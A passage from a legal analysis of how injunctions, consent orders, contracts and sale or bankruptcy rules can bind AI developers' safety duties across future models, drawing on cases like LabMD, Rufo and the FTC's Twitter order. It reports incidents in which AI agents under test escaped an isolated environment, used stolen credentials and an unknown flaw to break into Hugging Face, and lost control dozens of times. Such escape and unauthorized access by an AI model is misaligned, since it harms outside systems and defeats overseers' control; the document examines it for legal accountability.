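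The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a harder test. OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to one of their evaluations on June 27 but advised that it did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. As of September, it was not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems.

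Even if a wish for speed influenced those decisions, OpenAI may not have broken its promise to consider only the mission. That promise applies to the board and the safety committee, and the agreement doesn't mention the engineers and managers who decide whether to restart a test. The committee can oversee how OpenAI develops and releases models, but it can't intervene in something it hasn't heard about. A duty to report every escape to the committee within a day would help close this gap for all later models.

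Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena a year after approving the restructuring, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). On November 16, California sued the nonprofit and the company in the San Francisco Superior Court, the court designated in the agreement for disputes. But the two claims described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* are unfair competition and public nuisance, not breach of the agreement.

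California may have chosen those claims because of what they allow. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, and it can challenge misleading statements without showing that OpenAI broke a particular term. The agreement could still matter later because it requires OpenAI to give the attorney general timely information about its operations before their regular meetings. His office complains that the company has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, the Los Angeles Times reported.

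In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California is also asking the judge to order the company to change its practices. With that order, the state could immediately ask the court to punish any breach as contempt, which it cannot do under the 2025 agreement. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

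## Injunctions and consent orders that reach future models

A judge can issue an injunction that binds a developer even if it has made no commitments. If California wins its case against OpenAI, an injunction could govern how the company tests models it has not yet designed. American courts make orders about future products, but the terms must be clear and fit the wrong the plaintiff proved.

### What an order must contain

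Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d) requires every injunction to give its reasons, state its terms specifically and describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do or stop doing. The order itself must contain that description rather than refer to the complaint or another document. Florida's Rule 1.610(c) is very similar. California has no single such rule, but its courts require an injunction to be definite enough for the defendant to know what it forbids.

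Because of the ban on referring to other documents, a federal judge generally could not order Harrow to "follow its safety framework". The judge would have to copy the relevant promises, such as thirty days of outside testing before each launch, into the order. Harrow's duty to the court would then stay the same even if it rewrote its framework.

Under the federal and Florida rules, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone else who acts together with them and has actual notice of the order. California's courts reach a similar result through case law. Harrow therefore could not hire a contractor to launch Finch 3 for it. But the injunction would not stop its rival Bexley, acting independently, from launching an equally dangerous model.

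The order's scope also depends on what the defendant did wrong. In *NLRB v. Express Publishing* (1941), the National Labor Relations Board ordered a newspaper publisher that had refused to bargain with a union not to interfere with its employees' legal rights in any way. The Supreme Court found this too broad. A court can forbid acts of the same type as the proven violation, or acts that the defendant's past conduct makes likely, but one violation does not justify forbidding every other kind.

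Within that limit, an order can cover products that nobody complained about. A 1959 Colgate-Palmolive commercial appeared to show a razor shaving sandpaper softened by the company's shaving cream, but the "sandpaper" was plexiglass sprinkled with sand. The FTC banned such undisclosed mock-ups in the company's advertisements for any product, and in 1965 the Supreme Court upheld the ban. Colgate had used the trick in three commercials, so the Court thought the company might use it again to sell something else. By the same reasoning, a court that found Harrow had tested Finch 2 in an insecure environment could order it to secure its tests of every later model. A term about how Finch talks to children would be harder to justify.

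Court orders have also covered future products. The federal antitrust settlement with Microsoft, which a court approved in 2002, covered the current versions of Windows and their successors, including two unreleased versions identified by code name, Longhorn (later Windows Vista) and Blackcomb. The court later extended much of the order until 2011, so it covered Windows 7 too. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, and in 2025 he barred exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini AI app as well. The app did not exist when the government sued in 2020, but Google could have used the same tactics to promote it. Google appealed.

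### *LabMD* and "reasonable" safeguards

Requiring "reasonable safeguards" is the simplest way to cover every later model, since those words fit any technology, but *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) shows why this may fail. An employee of LabMD, a medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer, installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal information on about 9,300 people. The FTC decided LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice and ordered it to run a security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

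The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the order aside. It assumed that LabMD's conduct had been unlawful, but held that the order was unenforceable because it required LabMD to meet a standard of reasonableness without explaining that standard.

The judges illustrated the problem with an imaginary hearing. The FTC complains that LabMD has left out a security measure. The FTC's expert testifies that any reasonable program would include it, and LabMD's expert disagrees. The judge cannot hold LabMD in contempt, because the order never clearly required the measure. If the judge adds it to the order, the FTC can return to ask for another, and the judge gradually ends up managing the company's security.

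Precise terms are easier to enforce but go out of date. The table gives some terms that a court might impose on Harrow.

| Term | Could a judge enforce it? | Would it still work for Finch 6? |
|---|---|---|
| "Use reasonable safeguards against hacking" | Doubtful | Yes, if a judge could enforce it |
| "Help with fewer than 2% of the 500 requests attached to this order" | Yes | Perhaps not, because Finch 6 may have learned to refuse those 500 and little else |
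| "Use the filter now installed on Finch 2" | Yes | Probably not, because attackers will have had years to get around it |
| "Before each launch, give a tester approved by the court thirty days to seek hacking help from the model, and fix any method that works in more than 2% of attempts" | Probably | Yes, if the tester keeps up with the technology |

The last term is the best of these because it fixes the deadline, the tester's role and the result, but lets the tester choose new methods for each model. Harrow could still argue about whether two similar tricks are one method or two, but that is a much narrower argument than one about what is reasonable.

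In 2020, after *LabMD*, the FTC announced that its data security orders had become more specific, with requirements such as staff training, access controls and encryption, and that senior managers would have to certify compliance every year. The orders still contained a general duty to run a security program. *LabMD* does not bind state courts in Florida or California, although a developer's lawyers would cite it.

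### What happens after a breach

In federal court, a plaintiff must prove civil contempt by clear and convincing evidence. A judge can then order compensation, or a fine that grows daily until the company obeys. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a judge should not find civil contempt if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred the conduct. Doubt about whether the order covers Finch 3 would therefore help Harrow. Criminal contempt, which punishes past disobedience, requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

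Contempt in California ordinarily carries a maximum penalty of only a $1,000 fine and five days in jail for each act. A separate statute allows a civil penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction against unfair competition, and each day of a continuing violation is a separate violation. If Harrow kept a forbidden Finch 3 on sale for sixty days, and the court counted one violation a day, the maximum would be $360,000, which a large developer could earn in minutes. The state would need to persuade the judge to count violations by customer or by attack, or to order Harrow to withdraw the model. California courts can also jail a person who refuses to perform a required act until they comply, which managers would presumably take more seriously than a fine.

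### California's case over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT‑5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment it meant to keep isolated, according to City & State PA (2026). The models reached the internet and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Associated Press reported that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. About 700 agents allegedly took part over two and a half days.

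The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards from models during training and experiments. There can be good reasons to do this, because a test of a model's full hacking ability may not work if the model refuses to hack. But it means an order covering only released models would not have applied to this attack, so an order meant to prevent another one has to apply from the first risky experiment.

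California's two claims could lead to quite different orders. One is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it tests its models. If the state proved only that OpenAI misled people, a court would most naturally forbid misleading statements. OpenAI could then comply by describing its tests more honestly, without changing how it runs them.

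The unfair competition claim also covers unauthorized access to other people's systems. The second claim is that the unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which means it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. Either claim could support an order about the tests. For example, a judge could require OpenAI to have staff watch every test of a model with advanced hacking abilities and stop the test within minutes of any sign of escape. That order would apply to Sol's successors whatever OpenAI called them.

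The judge would have to decide whether to require precautions or results. An order that "no OpenAI agent shall leave its test environment" would be clear, but OpenAI may be unable to guarantee compliance. When the company tested its own defenses during its September pause, some agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. An order requiring precautions would be fairer, but the company could take every listed precaution with real agents comparable to Finch and still lose control of one.

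Besides objecting to being singled out, OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. Because an injunction is meant to prevent future harm, OpenAI could also argue that these changes make one no longer necessary. California's best answer is probably that the attack was not an isolated accident, since OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

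CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta blaming an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. If he can prove that, it would help justify a broad order, since a company's culture can easily outlast a model. No court had ruled on the allegations by November 17, and none appears to have done so by early December.

### Florida's request to stop development

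Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of a man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state wants an injunction, damages and up to $10,000 per violation. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime.

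OpenAI moved the lawsuit to federal court, but a judge sent it back because the federal court lacked jurisdiction over the state's claims, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction while the case continued. The request also cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked other companies' servers and entered government websites (Sutton, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, 2026).

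The proposed order would bar OpenAI from developing any model without independent guardrails and approval. It would also bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, describing it as safe or reliable, giving it false human attributes, or letting it prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

The term on development suits later models well because it covers all of them and applies before release, so OpenAI could not avoid it by keeping a model for internal use. "Approval" is also easier to enforce than "reasonable safeguards", because an independent body has either approved a model or not. But WLRN's account of the request does not identify that body or give a standard for its decisions. The term would also cover a harmless model for sorting email as well as one that can attack a bank. A judge might fix both problems by naming a reviewer and adding a capability threshold.

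Connecting the order to the wrong is harder. Most of the original claims concern how ChatGPT interacts with its users and how OpenAI describes it, and Uthmeier filed them before the Hugging Face attack. A judge could reasonably conclude that they support terms about minors and advertising, but not a ban on developing new models. Florida could amend its complaint to add the later incidents.

The order's reach is also in some doubt. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that the law behind the request provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state". Courts can sometimes order a defendant to act outside the state, but a Florida judge may hesitate to supervise research in San Francisco. If the order covered only work done in Florida, OpenAI could probably comply without changing much.

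Florida named Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities. The Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman personally directed the design and safety policies of ChatGPT. An order against Altman could still bind him at a new company, whereas an order against OpenAI alone would bind him only in his work for OpenAI or with people acting for it.

Uthmeier used OpenAI's own warnings as evidence. Altman had told the UN Security Council that his company should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control, and Paul Christiano, a new board member, had warned of a catastrophic loss of control. Quoting such statements is fair, but it may lead other executives to say less about the dangers.

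OpenAI answered the motion by pointing to its training pause and calling for industry-wide rules. Three days later it resumed training without the outside approval that the proposed order would have required. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported that the decision was up to the judge. In October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the request without mentioning a ruling, and none appears to have been issued by early December.

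### Anthropic's proposal to let courts block a release

In a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, dated October 15, 2026, Anthropic proposed letting the government ask a court to block a model if a review finds that it poses a serious risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. Officials would not need to wait for an attack or prove that the developer had deceived anyone. Under such a statute, the court would rely on evidence about the model itself instead of requiring the usual link to a past wrong.

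The threshold for "serious" could be high. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposals for Congress would allow a block only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophe. As far as anyone has reported, the Hugging Face attack caused far less harm than that, though a court might still find that the models behind it threatened far worse.

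Under Anthropic's proposal, the government would have to go to court before it could stop a model. In September, US senators were debating a law that would instead let the government block a release and leave the developer to challenge the decision in court. The difference matters most when time is short. If a hearing takes three weeks and Harrow plans to launch Finch 4 in two, Harrow could sell an unsafe model for a week under Anthropic's approach unless the judge issued an emergency order. Under the senators' approach, a safe model could sit unused for those three weeks. Releasing an unsafe model may be impossible to reverse if Harrow publishes the weights.

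Anthropic has an interest in the answer. In June the Trump administration ordered it to restrict foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and later lifted the order. A court hearing would give the company a chance to contest such a decision before it took effect. Anthropic also opposes requiring "kill switches" that can shut down a whole model, and prefers to disable individual agents or cut off individual customers. These narrower measures may be enough when one customer misuses Finch, but would do little if every copy had the same flaw.

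If a court blocked only Finch 4, Harrow could offer a slightly changed Finch 4.1, and officials would need another review and perhaps another hearing. To avoid this, the court could block "Finch 4 and any other Harrow model with the ability described in this order until the reviewer confirms that safeguards prevent its use".

### The FTC's order against Twitter

The FTC put Twitter under a twenty-year order in 2011, after hackers took control of accounts. The order barred Twitter from misleading users about privacy and security. But from 2013 to 2019, the company asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts and also used them to target advertisements. In May 2022, it agreed to pay $150 million and accept a stricter order lasting another twenty years.

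Besides regulating the misuse of phone numbers, the 2022 order required Twitter to run a privacy and security program, have independent assessors check it, and examine the risks of new products that use people's data. The last duty works well for successive products because it applies to each new one, so the FTC did not have to foresee that the company would one day supply data for a chatbot called Grok.

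Elon Musk bought Twitter five months later. That December, he told staff to give outside journalists extensive access to internal systems. According to a 2024 letter from Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, following his instructions would have violated the order, but longtime security employees intervened and limited the access. So the order affected the company's conduct even after it had changed owners and lost many of its managers. Employees are in a stronger position to refuse an instruction if they can point to a legal duty.

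In July 2023 the company, now called X Corp, asked a federal court to end or change the order and to stop the FTC from questioning Musk under oath. It accused the agency of harassment and of pressuring the company's outside assessor. A magistrate judge refused that November, in part because the FTC, not the court, had issued the administrative order that contained the privacy duties.

X Corp then petitioned the FTC itself on May 15, 2026 (Budington, *X's FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*, 2026). It asked the agency to cancel the order or end it in 2026, sixteen years early. X Corp claimed that the terms were "imposed on a company that no longer exists" (MediaPost, *Musk To FTC*, 2026). It also argued that everyone responsible for the original failures had left, that it now had an excellent privacy program, and that the order cost millions of dollars and duplicated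 other rules. According to the FTC (2026), X Corp also claimed that lifting the order would protect free speech and was critical to American leadership in AI.

The claim about the company's identity is weak. X Corp absorbed Twitter through a merger, and the surviving company in a merger normally takes on the other's obligations. Three Democratic senators pointed out that the order also covers Twitter's "successors and assigns", except for separate businesses that do not handle the relevant data (Gorge News Center's *Wyden, Colleagues Demand FTC Reject X's Petition to Evade Privacy Obligations* (2026)). They argued that any company could escape an order if changing its name and managers were enough.

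X Corp's argument about cost and duplication is stronger, since an order that only repeats other laws achieves little. But those laws may not provide the same independent assessments. In 2024, Ireland's privacy regulator had to go to court before X agreed to stop using a set of Europeans' posts to train AI, which makes it harder to accept that the company can now supervise itself. X Corp also partly admits, in its argument about AI leadership, that the order still affects what it wants to do.

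In public comments, privacy groups opposed the petition, while a group of twelve states led by Iowa supported it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). Konnath (2026) reported in *FTC Must Deny Musk 'Pardon' For X's Violations, Chopra Says* that Rohit Chopra, a former FTC commissioner, called the proposed release from the order a "pardon" and warned that it would expose users to more fraud and abuse.

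Federal law gives the FTC 120 days to decide such a request. If the agency counted from May 15, the deadline was September 12, but it does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. Only two of its five seats were filled when the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the President can fire commissioners at will, and Republicans held both (Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Says The President Can Fire FTC Commissioners*). An FTC order therefore protects the public only as long as the agency chooses to keep it. X Corp could not end the order on its own, as a developer can end its own policy, but it may need to persuade only two commissioners.

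### When an order can be changed

The FTC must reconsider an order if the company shows that changed conditions of law or fact require it, and may do so if the public interest requires it. A company usually has to show that a change has removed the need for the order or made it unfair or harmful. New managers would seldom be enough, because their successors might be careless again.

The leading case on changing court orders is *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). In 1979, officials in Boston agreed to build a jail with one prisoner per cell. The number of prisoners then grew faster than they expected, and the sheriff asked to put two men in some cells. The Supreme Court held that a party seeking to change a consent order must show a significant change in facts or law, and that the revision must be suited to that change. A party normally cannot rely on a change that it actually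 expected when it agreed to the order.

The limit on relief for changes a party expected helps keep successive AI models bound by a consent order. Suppose a developer, Harrow, agrees to test every Finch model for thirty days and later asks for relief because Finch 5 is much more capable than Finch 2. Harrow knew when it agreed that it would build better models, so the new model alone is a poor reason for relief. Harrow would have a stronger case if the required test stopped working for a reason nobody had foreseen, but even then the judge should replace the test rather than abolish testing.

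A plaintiff can also ask for changes. In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery* (1968), the Supreme Court allowed the government to seek stronger terms when an antitrust order had failed to achieve its purpose after ten years. Ten years is too long to wait for an AI order, so a court could schedule a review after each major release or every six months. The existing duty should continue until the judge changes it. Otherwise Harrow could file a request and launch a model before the judge rules.

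### Expertise and rivals

Judges know much less about AI than the companies they would supervise. Mehta wrote in the Google case that the court had to "gaze into a crystal ball", which he called "not exactly a judge's forte". A judge who misunderstood a model might require a useless test or forbid a helpful safeguard, and correcting the mistake could take months.

Courts can get expert help. The Microsoft order created a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code, and judges can appoint their own experts in other cases. A judge can also tell whether Harrow waited thirty days, submitted a report or fixed a listed flaw without knowing how to make Finch safe. But somebody has to choose those duties. The objection is therefore stronger against Florida's request, which leaves the guardrails undefined, than it would be against an order that gave an expert reviewer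 a defined task. Finding reviewers who are both qualified and independent of the leading developers may be difficult.

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is also partly right. Florida has pursued other technology companies, including Meta and Discord, but over child safety rather than how they train AI. If a court makes one developer test every model for thirty days while a competitor tests for five, the competitor can release each model 25 days sooner. Customers may then move to the competitor, whose models could be more dangerous. A statute would treat competitors more equally.

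Still, a company that breaks the law may already have gained an unfair advantage over more careful rivals, and an order can take some of it away. Waiting for a statute also leaves outsiders to bear the danger. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. States can sue other developers that do the same thing, and Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests. A court could reduce the unfairness by ending the order's special duties once a law imposes equally strict ones on everyone. That would give Harrow a good reason to lobby for the law and Bexley a good reason to oppose it.

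## Contracts, and what survives the sale of a developer

A customer can put safety terms in its contract for an AI model without waiting for a statute or a lawsuit. Suppose a hospital agrees to pay Harrow $60,000 a year for Finch over three years. Harrow will probably release several models in that time, and the contract can specify in advance what happens with each one.

### Terms that cover later versions

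The hospital could ask for a warranty, a promise about a product that gives the buyer a remedy if the promise proves untrue. It could also ask for more control over when Harrow changes the model.

| Term | Effect when Harrow launches Finch 3 | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty that every version supplied will refuse hacking requests | The hospital has a claim if Finch 3 helps hackers | The hospital must prove what it lost |
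| Right to stay on a fixed version | The hospital keeps Finch 2 | Finch 2 may have flaws that Harrow fixes only in Finch 3 |
| Notice and consent before a change | Harrow has to ask before it switches the hospital to Finch 3 | The hospital may not know how to judge the new model |
| Right to end the contract | The hospital can leave without paying for the remaining years | It needs a safer product to move to |
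| Agreed damages | Harrow pays a stated sum for each day of breach | A court may refuse to enforce a sum far above any likely loss |

The warranty should cover previews and models with other names, for the same reasons that any other scope clause should. The right to stay on Finch 2 needs an exception for emergencies. For example, if a simple trick makes Finch 2 reveal patients' records, Harrow should be able to withdraw it even if the hospital objects.

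These terms apply only to what Harrow supplies to the hospital. If the hospital refuses Finch 3, Harrow can still sell it to other customers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement for businesses warrants that every version of the services will match OpenAI's documentation "in all material respects" while the contract runs. But OpenAI writes the documentation. If Harrow used the same term, and its documentation said that Finch 2 refuses hacking requests but didn't say this of Finch 3, the warranty would probably not help the hospital with the newer model. The warranty also gives little protection for previews, because OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services.

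A customer can leave if an update materially reduces what the services can do, but must decide within five business days of OpenAI's notice. This right may not cover a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests, because that model could be said to have gained functions. Customers have a similar right if OpenAI materially weakens its security measures, but the five days run from the update itself, so a customer could miss the deadline before learning of the change.

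Under one clause, a customer with a signed order generally keeps its existing terms when OpenAI revises the agreement. But a revision that relates to a service or feature launched after the customer signed applies as soon as the customer uses it. Under a clause like this, the hospital's terms for Finch 2 would be secure, but Harrow could attach weaker ones to Finch 3.

OpenAI is more tightly bound on certain indemnities (its promises to cover legal claims against customers), which it cannot materially reduce without the customer's written agreement. So a large developer can give customers a veto over changes when it wants their business, and it could do the same for a safety term. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, records a newer version of the agreement that took effect on January 1, 2026, so some of these clauses may have changed.

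Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer less. Anthropic provides its services "as is", with no warranty about how its models behave, and can change the terms on 30 days' notice. Any other amendment needs both sides' signatures. A customer with enough bargaining power could therefore negotiate a safety term that Anthropic could not remove by posting a new version, though small customers are unlikely to get one.

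Some of the most capable models are available only through special access programs. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow the company to change or end such a program "with notice, if any". Little or no notice is hard on customers, but a developer may need to withdraw a dangerous model within hours.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's standard terms let a customer keep a model indefinitely. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* page offered at least six months' notice before retirement, subject to a footnote, and said each model would remain available until a given date at least a year after its launch. By 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page promised at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI announced on June 2, 2026 that it would shut down one image model on December 1, about six months later. Anthropic explains that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion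 to their number. It has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, but that doesn't give customers a right to use them.

Governments have more bargaining power than a hospital. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US agencies that buy through the General Services Administration (GSA) cover the products in an agency's first order and any later orders. A safety term added to that agreement could cover models the agency buys later. GSA's standard clause for commercial agreements has also required both sides to sign any material change, including one that lowers the level of service. An agency could use that clause to block the removal of a promise of thirty days' testing, but it would first have to get the promise into the contract.

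### Harm to people outside the contract

Suppose Finch 3 breaks the warranty and helps a criminal steal $5 million from the hospital and $20 million from a bank. OpenAI and Anthropic generally limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Under the same limit, Harrow would owe the hospital at most $60,000. OpenAI makes an exception for gross negligence and willful misconduct, and California law restricts limits on liability for deliberate harm, but the hospital would have to prove such conduct.

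The bank would get nothing under the contract, because it isn't a party. OpenAI's agreement expressly gives outsiders no rights and bars customers from bringing class actions. The bank could still sue Harrow for negligence, but it would have to show that Harrow had been careless, and Harrow's broken promise to the hospital might not be enough.

The hospital also has little reason to protect the bank. If Harrow offers a 15% discount in exchange for dropping the warranty, the hospital saves $9,000 a year and outsiders bear most of the added risk.

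One fix is to name outsiders as beneficiaries, which lets them enforce the promise. Harrow is unlikely to accept claims from everyone Finch might harm, but it might let one named organization seek an injunction. Under the usual American rule, Harrow and the hospital could still change the term until that organization relied on it, sued or accepted it at their request. The organization should therefore sign its acceptance at the start, and the contract should require its consent to any change.

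Harrow could also put up a bond. A bank might hold $20 million and pay it into a victims' fund if an arbitrator found that Harrow had released a model without the promised tests. Nobody would need to prove how much harm the missing tests caused, and the money would still be available if Harrow ran out of funds. American coal companies have to post bonds before they mine, and regulators can use the money to restore the land if a company doesn't. However, a court may treat a private bond as an unenforceable penalty if the amount bears no reasonable relation to the likely harm. Harrow could also decide that releasing a very profitable model was worth losing the bond.

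Neither repair works unless someone notices the breach. An independent monitor could check each release, but it has reason to be lenient if Harrow hires it, can replace it and receives its reports in private. The organization that can enforce the promise should choose the monitor and receive its findings, and Harrow should pay for the work.

### The CFIUS model

The US government already negotiates agreements with these features. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. It can let a risky deal go ahead under a mitigation agreement, in which the companies might promise to keep sensitive data in the United States or limit access to approved staff.

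Before accepting an agreement, the committee must consider whether the agreement will be effective, whether the government can verify compliance, and whether the government can monitor and enforce the terms. A promise that "Harrow will test its models responsibly" would fail on all three criteria. The thirty-day testing commitment that Harrow might offer the European Commission would come much closer to meeting them, especially if it also barred release until Harrow had fixed any serious weakness.

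CFIUS agreements often require an outside monitor or auditor whom the government approves and the company pays. After a breach, the government can impose a penalty, negotiate a plan to correct the problem or ask a court for an injunction. Since December 2024, the maximum penalty for each breach of a new agreement has been the greatest of $5 million, the value of the deal and the value of the investor's stake. If a foreign company bought Harrow for $3 billion, the penalty for one breach could be as high as $3 billion.

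Enforcement can still be slow. In 2024, CFIUS announced that T-Mobile had paid $60 million for breaking a 2018 agreement. The company had failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data in 2020 and 2021 and had not reported some incidents promptly. T-Mobile blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with those of Sprint, which it had just bought. An AI developer that absorbs another company could similarly lose track of its safety duties.

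The committee can get strong terms because the President can block a deal that threatens national security, while a hospital can only take its $60,000 elsewhere. The committee's power also depends on foreign investment, so it could do nothing if Corran were American and had no foreign backers. In February 2025, the Trump administration announced that mitigation agreements should generally consist of concrete actions that companies can finish within a set time. A duty to test every new model has no end date, so it does not fit that policy well.

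### Testing agreements with governments

Developers' agreements with government testing institutes are much looser. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to each company's "major new models" before and after release. The phrase covers models that did not yet exist, but a developer could argue that Finch 2.1 or Wren was not major.

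The arrangement carried over from one model to the next. The American institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their releases in late 2024. In 2025 the American institute found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

But neither institute can make a developer wait for its results, and cooperation is voluntary. The British government's 2025 memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI are explicitly not legally binding, so either side can stop cooperating without breaching a contract. A developer can also stay in such an arrangement but provide its models late. Google DeepMind gave the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March 2025.

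A government could strengthen these agreements by buying only models that its institute has had thirty days to test. A developer could still refuse the testing, but it would lose the government's business.

### When a buyer inherits a duty

If Corran wants Finch, what happens to Harrow's promises depends largely on how the sale takes place.

| What Corran does | Harrow's contracts | A court order against Harrow | Harrow's published safety policy |
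|---|---|---|---|
| Buys Harrow's shares | Continue | Continues | Continues until the new managers change it |
| Merges with Harrow | Usually pass to the merged company | Usually passes to it | The merged company can change it |
| Buys the weights, code and brand | Pass only if Corran takes them on | May bind Corran if it knew of the order and continues the business | Does not pass |
| Buys them out of bankruptcy | Pass only if Corran takes them on and the judge agrees | The judge may free Corran from some duties | Does not pass, though privacy promises have special protection |

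The leading American case on whether an order binds a company's buyer is *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973). The National Labor Relations Board had found that a soft-drink bottler illegally fired a driver, and it ordered the company to rehire him with back pay. The bottler then sold its business to All American Beverages, which knew about the order and kept much the same operations and staff. The Supreme Court held that the board, after giving All American a hearing, could require it to rehire the driver and share responsibility for his back pay. The Court thought this fair because a buyer who knows about an order can pay less for the business or make the seller promise to cover the cost.

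The decision concerned labor law, and a court might not extend it to AI. The argument for extending it would be strong if Corran bought the whole Finch business, kept its engineers and customers, and knew of an order to test every new model. It would be much weaker if Corran bought only the weights and built its own product from them. Even in the first case, the parties could disagree about whether the order also covered models Corran already sold under its own name.

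Contracts often include clauses about a sale of the business. Under OpenAI's agreement, a company that takes over the contract with substantially all of the business must keep its terms. Under Anthropic's terms, the original company also stays responsible after it transfers the contract. But these clauses don't bind someone who buys Finch without taking on the hospital's contract. The hospital could ask Harrow to promise to sell Finch only to a buyer who accepts the same safety terms. If the hospital learned of a sale in time, it could ask a court to stop Harrow from breaking that promise.

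Bankruptcy weakens these protections. A bankrupt company can reject a contract that both sides are still carrying out. The customer then has a claim for damages alongside other unpaid creditors, and it may be paid only in part. A judge can also let a buyer take the company's assets "free and clear" of other people's interests in them.

Courts have read that phrase broadly. When American Airlines bought most of the bankrupt airline TWA in 2001, TWA still owed flight attendants free travel under a settlement of a sex discrimination case. In 2003 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, where many large companies file for bankruptcy, held that American did not have to provide the travel. If an AI developer settled a lawsuit by promising to test later models, a company that bought the developer's business out of bankruptcy could likewise be free of that promise.

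In a 2016 case about defective General Motors ignition switches, however, another appeals court held that the sale of the company's assets did not protect the buyer from claims by people who had not received proper notice, or from claims about the buyer's own conduct after the sale. A buyer must also obey the laws that apply to its business, so if Corran bought Finch in bankruptcy, it might escape Harrow's promises but would still have to comply with statutes that cover its later models.

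### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that imitate fictional characters and celebrities. Families sued the company over harm to children, including suicides. In October 2025, the company said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots by November 25, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). No court or regulator had ordered the change.

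Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It planned to license its technology to Disney and find another buyer for the chatbot business, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. State attorneys general had been negotiating with the company over its treatment of children but had not reached an agreement, and the limit on minors was still only company policy. If the states had secured a court order, they could have argued that the order should bind a buyer who knew about it.

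Alaska's acting attorney general, Cori Mills, warned that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Alaska Native News, *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Mills belonged to a coalition of 40 attorneys general that asked the court to make any buyer check users' ages, restrict minors' chats, respond to users in crisis and let people delete their data (UA.News, *40 US state attorneys general demand data protections from Character.AI*). These duties would have applied to the service whichever model it ran.

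Federal bankruptcy law protects privacy promises more than safety promises. If a company's privacy policy forbids it to transfer customers' personal information, the company can sell the information only in keeping with that policy, or after a privacy ombudsman is appointed and the judge considers whether the sale would break other laws. Congress created no similar process for safety promises, such as a promise to keep children away from a chatbot.

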